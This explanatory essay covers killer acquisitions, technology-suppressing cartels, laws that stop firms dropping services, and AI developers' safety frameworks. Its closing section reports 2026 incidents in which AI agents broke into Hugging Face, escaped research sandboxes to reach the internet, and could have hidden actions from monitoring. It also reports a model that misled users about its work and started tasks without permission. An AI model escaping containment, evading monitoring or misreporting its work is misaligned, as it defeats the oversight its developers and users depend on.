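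Killer acquisitions may be rarer in software. Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch's *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (2021) examined 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. The buyers discontinued most of the products, but the paper identified only one possible killer acquisition. Software companies often buy a small firm to employ its staff or to use its code in their own products.

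### Questcor and Sanofi

Questcor Pharmaceuticals sold Acthar, the only American drug based on the hormone ACTH. Doctors use Acthar to treat infantile spasms, a rare seizure disorder in babies. Its price rose from $40 a vial in 2001 to about $34,000, according to BioPharma Dive. In 2013 three companies were bidding for the American rights to Synacthen Depot, a synthetic alternative that Novartis owned. According to a summary of the complaint against Questcor by NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, Questcor outbid them with $135 million in guaranteed payments, after very little due diligence and with only vague plans for the drug. Questcor then left Synacthen undeveloped.

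Questcor said it had wanted to develop Synacthen for conditions that Acthar did not treat. According to Arnold & Porter's *Mallinckrodt Pays $100 Million in One of FTC's Last Antitrust Actions* (2017), the FTC called this a pretext because Questcor could have tested Acthar for the same conditions. Mallinckrodt, which had bought Questcor in 2014, denied the allegations but agreed to pay $100 million and license Synacthen to Marathon Pharmaceuticals.

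By BioWorld's calculation, the payment equalled about 35 days of Acthar sales, so it would hardly deter another company from doing the same. The licence could have helped patients more, but it came more than three years after the purchase, and Synacthen is not known to have won American approval since. Acthar's first direct competitor arrived in 2022, when another company brought back an old ACTH drug.

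The FTC acted earlier against Sanofi, which it called a monopoly supplier of drugs for Pompe disease, a genetic disorder that weakens the muscles. In May 2023 Sanofi agreed to pay up to $755 million for an exclusive licence to MZE001, an experimental Pompe drug from Maze Therapeutics. The FTC challenged the deal that December, alleging that it would eliminate a future competitor, and Sanofi abandoned it at once. Maze's chief executive said the agency had never before tried to block a licence for a drug at such an early stage, according to Duane Morris's *Sanofi Abandons Licensing Deal With Maze Therapeutics* (2023).

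Sanofi said it had planned to speed up the drug's development, but no court ruled on that claim. Citeline's *FTC Suit Kills Sanofi/Maze Licensing Deal* suggested that the test of the FTC's theory would be whether another company brought MZE001 to market. In 2024 the Japanese drug company Shionogi licensed MZE001 for $150 million up front. The drug therefore still had a developer after the FTC's challenge, but whether patients benefit will depend on its trials.

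### When the buyer drops its own project

A buyer may instead keep the rival's project and drop its own, which economists call a reverse killer acquisition. Users lose one of the two products either way, but outsiders may find the reverse kind harder to notice because they may never have heard of the buyer's project.

When Johnson & Johnson bought the Swiss drug company Actelion in 2017, both were testing similar new insomnia drugs. According to Financier Worldwide's *Life sciences antitrust*, the European Commission concluded that the merger made it more likely that one of the two drugs would be delayed or cancelled. Johnson & Johnson won approval by giving up influence over Actelion's drug and giving its development partner more control over the Johnson & Johnson drug. In 2023 the Commission and the British competition authority objected to Adobe's planned $20 billion purchase of Figma,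 a design software company, partly because Adobe had cut back its own competing work, and Adobe abandoned the deal.

These conditions protected both insomnia projects without requiring the authorities to judge which drug was better. But the authorities could impose them only because they reviewed the merger in advance. The US Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions of any size that may substantially lessen competition, but companies normally have to give notice only of deals above a threshold, $133.9 million in 2026. The FTC and the Department of Justice can still investigate smaller deals if they hear about them. Years after Covidien bought Newport, the maker of cheap ventilators, some FTC officials called for an investigation of the deal, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

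The merger guidelines that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department adopted in 2023 treat buying a likely future competitor as a possible antitrust violation, even if that company has nothing on sale yet. Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump made chair of the FTC in 2025, kept the guidelines in force.

EU merger control depends mostly on the companies' turnover, so it can miss the purchase of a laboratory that has no sales. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission could not review such deals at the request of countries that lacked the power to review them. The Commission can still accept a case from a country that has that power, as it did with Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai. The EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements may also apply to licences and partnerships that fall outside merger control, according to Paul, Weiss' *Overview of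 the Lear Report and the DG-Comp Workshop*.

### The smog case and the AdBlue cartel

Companies can also suppress a technology without buying anyone, by agreeing that none of them will use it first. In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers shared patents on these devices without charge and, according to the complaint, agreed to introduce new devices on the same date so that none would gain by moving first.

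The government alleged that the carmakers waited until their 1963 models to equip cars sold outside California with a simple device that recycles engine fumes, although some could have done so a year earlier. It also accused them of telling California that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from outside suppliers in 1964, the carmakers equipped their 1966 models with exhaust controls.

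The carmakers settled the case that autumn without admitting wrongdoing. They promised to license the shared patents to anyone without royalties and not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls. States and cities later sought an order requiring the carmakers to fit controls to older cars. A federal appeals court refused in 1976, reasoning that such an order would reduce pollution but would not restore competition.

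The European Commission decided a similar case in July 2021. Many diesel cars remove nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, by spraying a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. More thorough cleaning uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group discussed tank sizes, the distance between refills and average AdBlue consumption. They assured one another that none would clean exhaust much better than the law required.

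All the carmakers had technology that could reduce emissions further than the law required. But larger tanks take up space, drivers dislike refilling them, and few buyers would pay extra for cleaner air that benefits everyone. A carmaker that sold a noticeably cleaner car might still have forced the others to follow. The agreement removed that risk, so the industry aimed only for the legal minimum.

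The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel. That reward gave it a reason to expose an agreement that car buyers could not have discovered. The Commission had never before punished a cartel that restricted only technical development. Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests was a separate matter. The fines did not reduce emissions from cars already on the road.

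### Product hopping and the order to keep selling Namenda

In 2014 New York's attorney general challenged a more direct form of product hopping than the one Gilead's patients alleged. Forest Laboratories, which Actavis bought that year, sold Namenda IR, a twice-daily tablet for Alzheimer's disease. Competitors would be able to launch generic copies from July 2015, but in 2013 Forest had introduced Namenda XR, a once-daily capsule with patents lasting until 2029.

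When a doctor prescribes a brand-name drug, state laws usually allow or require pharmacists to supply an equivalent generic. Generic makers depend on this substitution because they spend little on advertising. But a copy of the twice-daily tablet would not count as equivalent to the once-daily capsule, so patients who had already switched to the capsule would need a new prescription to get the cheaper drug.

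Forest could promote the capsule while still selling the tablets, which lawyers call a soft switch. It expected about 30 percent of patients to move to the capsule this way before generics arrived. In February 2014 it instead announced a hard switch, saying it would stop selling the tablets that August. It expected this to move between 80 and 100 percent of patients, and few were likely to switch back, because doctors avoid unnecessary changes for people with Alzheimer's.

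New York sued in September. Actavis argued that its patents entitled it to stop selling its own drug, and that the capsule was more convenient. In December a federal judge ordered it to keep the tablets available on the existing terms until 30 days after generics could enter the market. The appeals court upheld the order in May 2015. It held that a company may normally introduce a new product or withdraw an old one, but that Actavis had combined the two to force patients to switch and keep generics out.

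Courts rarely order a company to keep selling a product, and Namenda was an unusually easy case for such an order. Actavis already made the tablets at a profit, the order lasted about eight months, and generic makers were waiting to take over. A court could not use the same reasoning to make a company support an unprofitable implant that nobody else wanted to make, because there would be no competition to protect. Nor is a hard switch automatically illegal. In a 2016 case about repeated changes to an acne drug, another appeals court ruled for the drug company, partly because patients had many alternatives.

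### Can AI developers agree to slow down?

The rule against agreements to hold technology back becomes a problem when the technology is dangerous. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI developers to slow their work on the most capable models and said the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions. Any developer is free to slow down alone, but it may lose customers to rivals that do not. An agreement to slow down together would reduce that risk, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that lawyers could describe it as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

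Good intentions are a weak defence against a charge of restricting competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger, and said that only Congress could make an exception to antitrust law on those grounds.

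Lawyers quoted in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* disagree about how far that reasoning applies to AI. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies weakened their position by talking about slowing down, because economists look at whether an agreement reduces output. He thinks the companies could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated any delay as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He thinks the law would allow the delay as a necessary part of a legitimate collaboration.

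Lawrence's argument is stronger for a specific test than for a general slowdown. Suppose three developers agree not to release a model until it passes a test of whether it helps people make pathogens. A court could ask whether the test measures a real danger and whether a shorter delay would have been enough. If they instead agree to halve their spending on new models for a year, the benefits are harder to establish and the loss of competition is obvious. The AdBlue case also shows why the content of a safety agreement matters. Developers that agreed never to exceed a minimum level of protection would be suppressing safety measures, even if they called it a safety standard.

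American officials have mostly said no exemption is necessary. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to cover the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

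Such assurances cover some kinds of cooperation better than others. Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement that companies may share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq notes that the statement does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. An official's assurance also would not prevent a customer or smaller competitor from suing.

The Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the antitrust agencies had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Companies can ask the agencies to review a plan in advance, but an answer often takes months. Just Security, a law and policy website, considers that too slow when collaboration is urgent.

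European law has a general exception for agreements that promote technical progress. To qualify, an agreement must also give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and not eliminate it. Companies assess for themselves whether their agreement qualifies and risk a fine if they are wrong. An agreement among all the leading developers to slow down would have difficulty meeting the condition that it not eliminate competition.

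### The proposed exemption

Congress has considered a specific exemption. Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June for the annual defence bill, would let companies share information to coordinate a delay in training or releasing AI. In July, members of both parties introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which goes further by expressly covering agreements to delay or limit AI. The office of Senator Schiff, one of the bill's sponsors, lists Google among the bill's supporters.

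Latta's amendment would require companies to notify the attorney general and the FTC before a coordinated delay, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction. Qualifying risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, AI that people cannot control or shut down, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to these dangers. A slowdown aimed at preventing dangerous self-improvement could therefore qualify, but one meant only to give safety research more time might not.

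A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The government could still seek an order to stop the collaboration, and the exemption would not apply if either agency decided that the companies were unreasonably restricting competition. These limits protect customers from a disguised cartel, but they leave companies unsure whether they can rely on the exemption.

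The notices would be exempt from public disclosure. Secrecy could protect details of a dangerous capability, but customers and smaller rivals might not learn that the largest developers had agreed to a delay. Publishing a summary of the risk and the length of the delay would let outsiders question an agreement without revealing how to misuse the model.

Critics suspect the large companies' motives. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. The leading developers would want any slowdown to include their smaller rivals, who might otherwise catch up,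 but including them could also protect the leaders' position. If Congress instead required every developer to meet the same safety conditions, the companies would not need to agree with one another. American law already lets them lobby for such a rule together.

The exemption had gone into the defence bill by September (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*; Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Its fate since then is unclear. In late November, lawmakers still hoped to pass the bill by the end of the year (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), so no exemption was yet in force.

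## Services a company may not stop without permission

An American railway that wants to close a line must first get permission, whatever its motive. So must companies that want to stop carrying natural gas between states or providing telephone service. Their customers often have no other supplier, and Congress decided long ago that these companies should not decide alone when to stop. By contrast, New York had to sue Actavis and show a threat to competition before a court ordered the company to keep selling its Alzheimer's tablets.

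### How a railway closes a line

The Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, decides whether a freight railway may abandon a line. Under section 10903 of the U.S. Code's title on transportation, the railway must file an application with an understandable summary of its reasons and a statement that the line is available for sale or subsidy. It must also notify the governor of each affected state and the line's main recent customers, post notices in the stations, and advertise for three weeks in local newspapers. Customers may get earlier warning, because each railway must publish a diagram of its network that identifies the lines it plans to abandon.

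Anyone with an interest in the line can then object. Under the timetable in the Surface Transportation Board's *Abandonment and Discontinuance of Rail Lines and Rail Transportation* (1996), objectors have 45 days from the application, and the Board decides by day 110. It may approve the closure only if it finds that "public convenience and necessity" require or permit it. In practice, the Board weighs what users and their communities would lose against what the railway would lose by keeping the line open. The law sets no formula for this, but the Board must consider any serious harm to rural development.

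Even after a closure is approved, someone else can keep the line open by subsidising or buying it. The U.S. Code's *Offers of financial assistance to avoid abandonment and discontinuance* lets any person make an offer within four months of the application. The railway has to give potential bidders its estimate of the subsidy or price required, its reports on the track's condition, and its traffic and revenue figures. If a bidder with enough money comes forward, the railway can't close the line until the two sides agree or the Board sets the terms.

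The Board calculates a subsidy as the cost the railway would avoid by closing the line, minus the revenue the line brings in, plus a reasonable return on the line's value. Suppose a line brings in $200,000 a year, costs $260,000 to run and is worth $1 million. At a return of 8.88 percent, the Board's estimate of the industry's cost of capital for 2016, the subsidy is $60,000 plus $88,800, or $148,800 a year. If the line carries 1,000 carloads a year, that is about $149 per carload. Customers have a reason to fund the subsidy together if switching to trucks would cost them more than that in extra expense per carload. Otherwise, closing the line may well be the right decision.

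The Board may not set a sale price below fair market value. Its decision binds the railway, but the bidder has ten days to withdraw. A buyer must keep the line running for at least two years and can't sell it for five years except to the original railway, which discourages people from buying a line to scrap it. A subsidy lasts only a year unless both sides agree to a longer period.

This procedure separates the two losses in the earlier example of devices A and B. The railway can still put its money and staff into something more profitable, but it can't stop another operator from serving the customers it leaves behind. Unlike the funders' step-in rights, the procedure is open to people who never had a contract with the company.

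### Rescues and refusals

The town of North Judson, Indiana, used the procedure to buy a 32.97-mile line from the railway company CSX. The Surface Transportation Board approved the sale in 2004 and refused to reopen it in 2017, when a dispute arose over the town's actions, according to the Board's *FY 2017 Annual Report*.

A harder case involved a line of roughly 120 miles in south-eastern Colorado, which V&S Railway owned and wheat growers wanted to preserve. In May 2015 the Board temporarily barred V&S from removing track on part of the line while it considered the growers' complaint. KCVN and the Colorado Pacific Railroad then applied to buy the line under a separate programme, which lets the Board force a sale if service is inadequate for most of a line's customers or if the owner has listed the line as a candidate for abandonment. In July 2017 the Board found that the line qualified.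 It arranged mediation over the price, the parties reached an agreement, and the Board approved the sale that December. The power to force a sale preserved the line, but more than two and a half years passed between the order protecting the track and the approval of the sale.

Outright refusals are uncommon. Between 1970 and 1985, railways asked to abandon 36,900 miles of line, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, the Board's predecessor, refused permission for about 2,500 miles, or 6.9 percent, according to *Rail Abandonments* (1987), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. In 1995, the Commission held hearings on CSX's application to abandon a line between Tygart Junction and Bergoo, West Virginia, and rejected the application six months after receiving it, as Edwards, a federal appeals judge, later recounted.

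In fiscal year 2015, the Surface Transportation Board allowed railways to abandon about 861 miles of line in 46 cases and turned down one request, for 0.3 miles. No case ended in a sale through an offer of financial assistance. Between 2023 and 2025, the Board received an average of two filings a year connected with such offers, compared with 23 requests to use a route as a trail, according to its *60-Day Notice of Intent To Seek Extension of Approval of Collection* (2026). Turning a route into a trail costs much less than running trains on it, and it keeps the land available in case the railway returns.

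Nobody filed a full application in 2015 either. The railways used exemptions, including a fast procedure for lines that have carried no local traffic for two years. CSX used this procedure to stop service on 1.32 miles of track near Chicago. The Board published the notice on 20 March 2026, and the change was due to take effect on 19 April. Anyone who wanted to subsidise the service had until 30 March to say so.

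The fast procedure makes sense for a line that nobody uses, and it partly explains why refusals are so rare. But a railway might drive customers away with poor service and then cite the lack of traffic. The Surface Transportation Board does sometimes refuse an exemption, as it did in 1999 when it rejected requests from CSX and the Gauley River Railroad covering about 31 miles of line in West Virginia. A railway that is refused an exemption can still file a full application, so the refusal may only give objectors a more thorough hearing.

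A railway can also avoid a possible forced sale by withdrawing its request to abandon the line. The Surface Transportation Board allowed Norfolk Southern to do this for about a mile of track in Baltimore. A potential bidder was challenging the decision in court, according to the Board's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). After withdrawing, the railway must still serve customers on reasonable request, though that duty may mean little on a line with no traffic.

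### Gas and telephone service

The laws on gas and telephone service use similar language but set different tests.

| Service | Who decides | Test for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Freight railway line | Surface Transportation Board | Public convenience and necessity require or permit it |
| Interstate gas service | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | The gas supply is too depleted to justify continuing, or public convenience or necessity permits stopping |
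| Interstate telephone service | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Stopping will not adversely affect public convenience and necessity |
| Medicines | The manufacturer | None, though some medicines require notice |

Under section 7(b) of the Natural Gas Act, a company may not abandon facilities or service without a hearing and the approval of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. This duty can continue after deliveries stop. In 1979 the US Supreme Court heard a case about gas producers in Texas who had stopped deliveries to an interstate pipeline because their wells seemed exhausted, and later found more gas under the same land. The Court held that they still owed that gas to the interstate market because nobody had obtained permission to abandon the service. Congress later freed most producers from the rule, but it still applies to interstate pipelines, which may close some minor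 facilities under a standing permission from the commission.

Section 214 of the Communications Act requires a telephone company to show that the public will not suffer if it ends a service, but the FCC's procedure makes this test easier to meet than its wording suggests. A company notifies its customers and applies, and the application is normally granted automatically after 31 or 60 days, depending on the type of company, unless the FCC intervenes. The FCC can therefore allow a service to end without writing a decision. In July 2025 it proposed to simplify the process further, arguing that companies were spending money on old copper networks that they could spend on faster ones.

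States can impose duties of their own. AT&T is the "carrier of last resort" in much of California, which means it must offer basic telephone service to anyone in those areas who asks. It applied to give up this role, but the state's utilities commission rejected the application in June 2024 because no other company had offered to take over. Many rural residents had told the commission that they had poor mobile coverage and relied on landlines in emergencies. AT&T said that customers were leaving copper lines anyway and that maintaining the lines held back investment in fibre. Both could be right, so the decision should depend mainly on whether customers have a replacement.

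### Medicines need notice, not permission

An American drug company can normally stop making a medicine without permission, even if patients depend on it. Federal law requires manufacturers of certain important prescription drugs to notify the FDA of any permanent halt in production, or any interruption likely to disrupt supply, and to give a reason. They must do this at least six months ahead or, if that isn't possible, as soon as practicable. If a company fails to notify the FDA, the agency can send a letter and publish it, but it can't order the company to keep making the drug.

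Notice gives the FDA time to look for other suppliers and doctors time to change prescriptions. In November 2023 Novo Nordisk announced that it would withdraw Levemir, a long-acting insulin, from the United States by the end of 2024. It cited manufacturing limits, reduced insurance coverage and the availability of other insulins. Patients had more than a year's warning of the final date, though some versions disappeared earlier. Patients who did better on Levemir than on the alternatives could complain, but no agency could weigh their loss against the company's reasons or require Novo Nordisk to help another manufacturer make the drug.

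European law already goes further in one small area. Companies can earn extra market protection by testing a medicine on children. If a company wants to stop selling the medicine after that protection expires, it must give the European Medicines Agency at least six months' notice and either transfer the authorisation to another company or let another company use its data. The public gave the company extra protection, so the public can reasonably ask it to help a successor in return.

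The European Commission's 2023 proposal to reform medicines law would extend this approach. A company that wanted to withdraw the authorisation for a critical medicine would first have to offer to transfer it, on reasonable terms, to another company that intended to sell the medicine. The transfer could save the new supplier from repeating clinical trials, but the supplier would still have to learn how to make the drug. Companies would also have to give a year's notice before they permanently stopped marketing a medicine. The European Parliament and member states reached a provisional agreement on the wider reform in December 2025.

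### The golden share in U.S. Steel

A golden share gives its holder, usually a government, a veto over named decisions. The US government obtained one in June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. President Biden had blocked the purchase that January on national security grounds, but President Trump allowed it on conditions that included the share. U.S. Steel now needs consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer production or jobs abroad, cut promised investments, or close or idle its plants before certain dates. Under the company's charter, Trump or someone he designates decides whether to consent while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments decide afterwards.

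The government had a reason to use the golden share within three months. In September 2025, U.S. Steel told workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop sending steel slabs there for processing. It planned to keep paying about 800 workers and to maintain the equipment. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick then called the company's chief executive and said Trump would use the share to prevent the move. U.S. Steel then said it would continue to supply the plant.

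The government got its result in days, while the Colorado wheat growers had waited years. But it held no public hearing on whether leaving a plant without work while paying its staff counted as idling it. It did not have to publish criteria for its decision, hear from customers or other steel towns, or explain why Granite City deserved protection. A railway and its opponents can both challenge the Board's reasoning in court. U.S. Steel could perhaps have disputed the meaning of its charter, but it would have been arguing with a government whose tariffs protect its business.

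An official with this much discretion could protect a plant because it is important or because its location is politically useful. He could also approve a closure that workers oppose, and they would have no right to make him reconsider. A published test forces decision-makers to give reasons that others can challenge, though it doesn't remove politics, since presidents nominate the members of the Surface Transportation Board too.

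The veto also did not provide for the cost of keeping the plant running. Nippon Steel had accepted that risk to complete the purchase, so it had little reason to complain. The cost may have been small, since U.S. Steel announced that December it would restart a blast furnace at Granite City, citing customer demand.

### The cost of making a company continue

A company forced to continue an unprofitable service can run out of money. By the 1970s many American railways were losing money on lines they could not quickly get permission to close, and trucks had taken much of their traffic. Penn Central, the largest railway in the north-east, went bankrupt in 1970. Congress created Conrail to take over its lines and those of other failed railways, and spent billions of dollars on it.

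Congress responded by making it easier for railroads to abandon lines. As GAO explains, laws passed in 1976 and 1980 shortened the abandonment process and allowed exemptions, but did not change the criteria for deciding cases. *Title 45—Railroads* of the U.S. Code gave Conrail a faster process, in which it could declare that a line earned too little and apply to abandon it 90 days later. The commission then had to approve the application within another 90 days unless someone offered financial assistance. Congress no longer made Conrail serve those lines at a loss, but it still gave others a chance to keep them open.

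The US Constitution also limits what regulators can demand. In 1920, Louisiana wanted a lumber company to keep running its small, loss-making railway, arguing that the business as a whole was profitable. The Supreme Court held that the state could not force the company to spend its lumber profits on the railway. Regulators have more power to require an unprofitable service within a regulated business that is profitable overall. But an order to support one device at a loss, just because another makes money, might face the same objection. A subsidy from users or the government would largely avoid that objection.

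A company may stay out of a market if it expects that it won't be allowed to leave. In the 1960s and 1970s, gas producers had a reason to sell new gas only within their own state, because once they sold it across state lines they could not stop without permission. Federal price controls were probably the stronger deterrent, since unregulated buyers within the state often paid more. Each rule made the other worse, because a producer who accepted the low federal price could not easily leave for a better one.

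The railway procedure reduces these dangers by letting the owner leave once somebody else takes over or pays. It works best where the service already exists. A railway line has customers who know what they would lose, accounts that show what it earns, and land and rails that would still be worth money if the trains stopped. Other companies also know how to run trains. An established medicine has some of the same advantages, although its factory may be hard to replace. The Argus II had known users and a stock of parts, so a hearing in 2019 could at least have found out the cost of continuing to supply them and whether a charity would pay.

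Forcing a company to finish an invention is harder than forcing it to maintain an existing service. When GSK decided not to run the large trial of its tuberculosis vaccine, there were no sales from which to calculate a subsidy, and nobody knew who would benefit or whether the vaccine worked well enough to sell. A regulator who ordered a company to continue would have to decide how many scientists it should assign and when the results were bad enough to stop. Even then, a reluctant team could follow every instruction and make no progress. Most experimental drugs fail, so the order would often keep people working on projects that should have ended. Requiring the company to give notice and consider offers would be less risky, but bidders would need access to its data to know what they were buying, and its scientists might be the only people who could finish the work.

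## Safety rules and outside checks on AI companies

The laws on railways and telephone lines deal with companies that want to stop providing a service. With advanced AI, the problem is more often that a company can profit by training a more capable model or releasing it sooner, when the public might be safer if it waited. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, do not need an American regulator's approval to train or release them. They wrote their own rules on when to hold back, and since 2025 several governments have made parts of those rules compulsory.

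### How a capability threshold works

A safety framework links what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is reached when tests suggest that a new model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic must then use classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. It must also limit who gets exemptions from them, look for ways around them, and protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic calls these safeguards ASL-3 and first applied them in May 2025.

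It is often hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.

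Anthropic's staff draft a report on the risks, and other employees review it. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the danger. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a report, and it must approve the reviewers.

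At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the Foundation's safety committee can stop a release. OpenAI's framework has two main levels, High and Critical. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach Critical for hacking. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that OpenAI made the model refuse advanced requests, such as those for working attack code, and planned to give vetted security specialists wider access. Even a model at the highest level can therefore go on sale if the company thinks its safeguards are strong enough.

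### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic originally promised to temporarily stop training more powerful models if they outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In February 2026 the company removed that promise. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing safeguards. The old policy had treated security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model's weights as a future requirement, but the new one makes it a recommendation for the industry.

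Anthropic's main stated reason was that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," as Futurism reports. Anthropic also said that uncertain test results had made it hard to persuade others of the danger, that the federal government had done little, and that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest protections. Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive duties.

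Two promises to delay remain, both for models that could make AI advance twice as fast as it did between 2018 and 2024. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risk under control, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably when a delay would matter most. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself. In a later version, it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

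Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some no longer expect any AI company's promises to interfere much with its business. Chris Painter, the director of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the new risk reports. But Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without a fixed limit keeps finding reasons to accept a little more danger.

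Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. They fault Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was binding, but they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability.

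The change in Anthropic's policy matters most for outside scrutiny. Under the old policy, an employee or journalist could point to a missing safeguard and ask why training had not stopped. Now Anthropic can answer that it weighed the risks and benefits and decided to continue. Its regular reports will reveal more of that reasoning, but as Williams and Freund note, publishing a report would attract much less attention than pausing.

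### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work within months of the new policy, although no rival had agreed to do the same.

OpenAI paused first, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. For two weeks, it stopped using reinforcement learning on models it planned to release. This kind of training rewards a model's successful attempts. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) attributed the pause to risks the company had found in Astra, while Standart linked it to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it used the time to improve security, isolation and monitoring. It then began releasing Astra on 3 September, so the visible consequence was a short delay.

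The next pause began on about 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. Some found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions before resuming training on 1 October.

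OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier AI training about three weeks earlier, so outsiders could not question the restart beforehand. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

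OpenAI also cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays the *Wall Street Journal*, the model wrote better than its predecessor and completed long tasks with less help. But it more often misled users about what it had done, started tasks without permission, and tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

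Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "an extremely high bar" for releases, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Neither that account nor InfoCity's mentions the Foundation's safety committee, so they don't show whether the committee took part. Outsiders must rely largely on the company's description of its tests.

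OpenAI made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference, which must have been embarrassing. But it had released two other GPT-6 models the week before and planned to use GPT-6.1 as the basis for further training. By late October, Mowshowitz was looking ahead to a version 6.2. The decision fits poorly with Lévesque's claim that AI companies resolve every conflict in favour of money, though a model that lies about its work would also have been a bad product.

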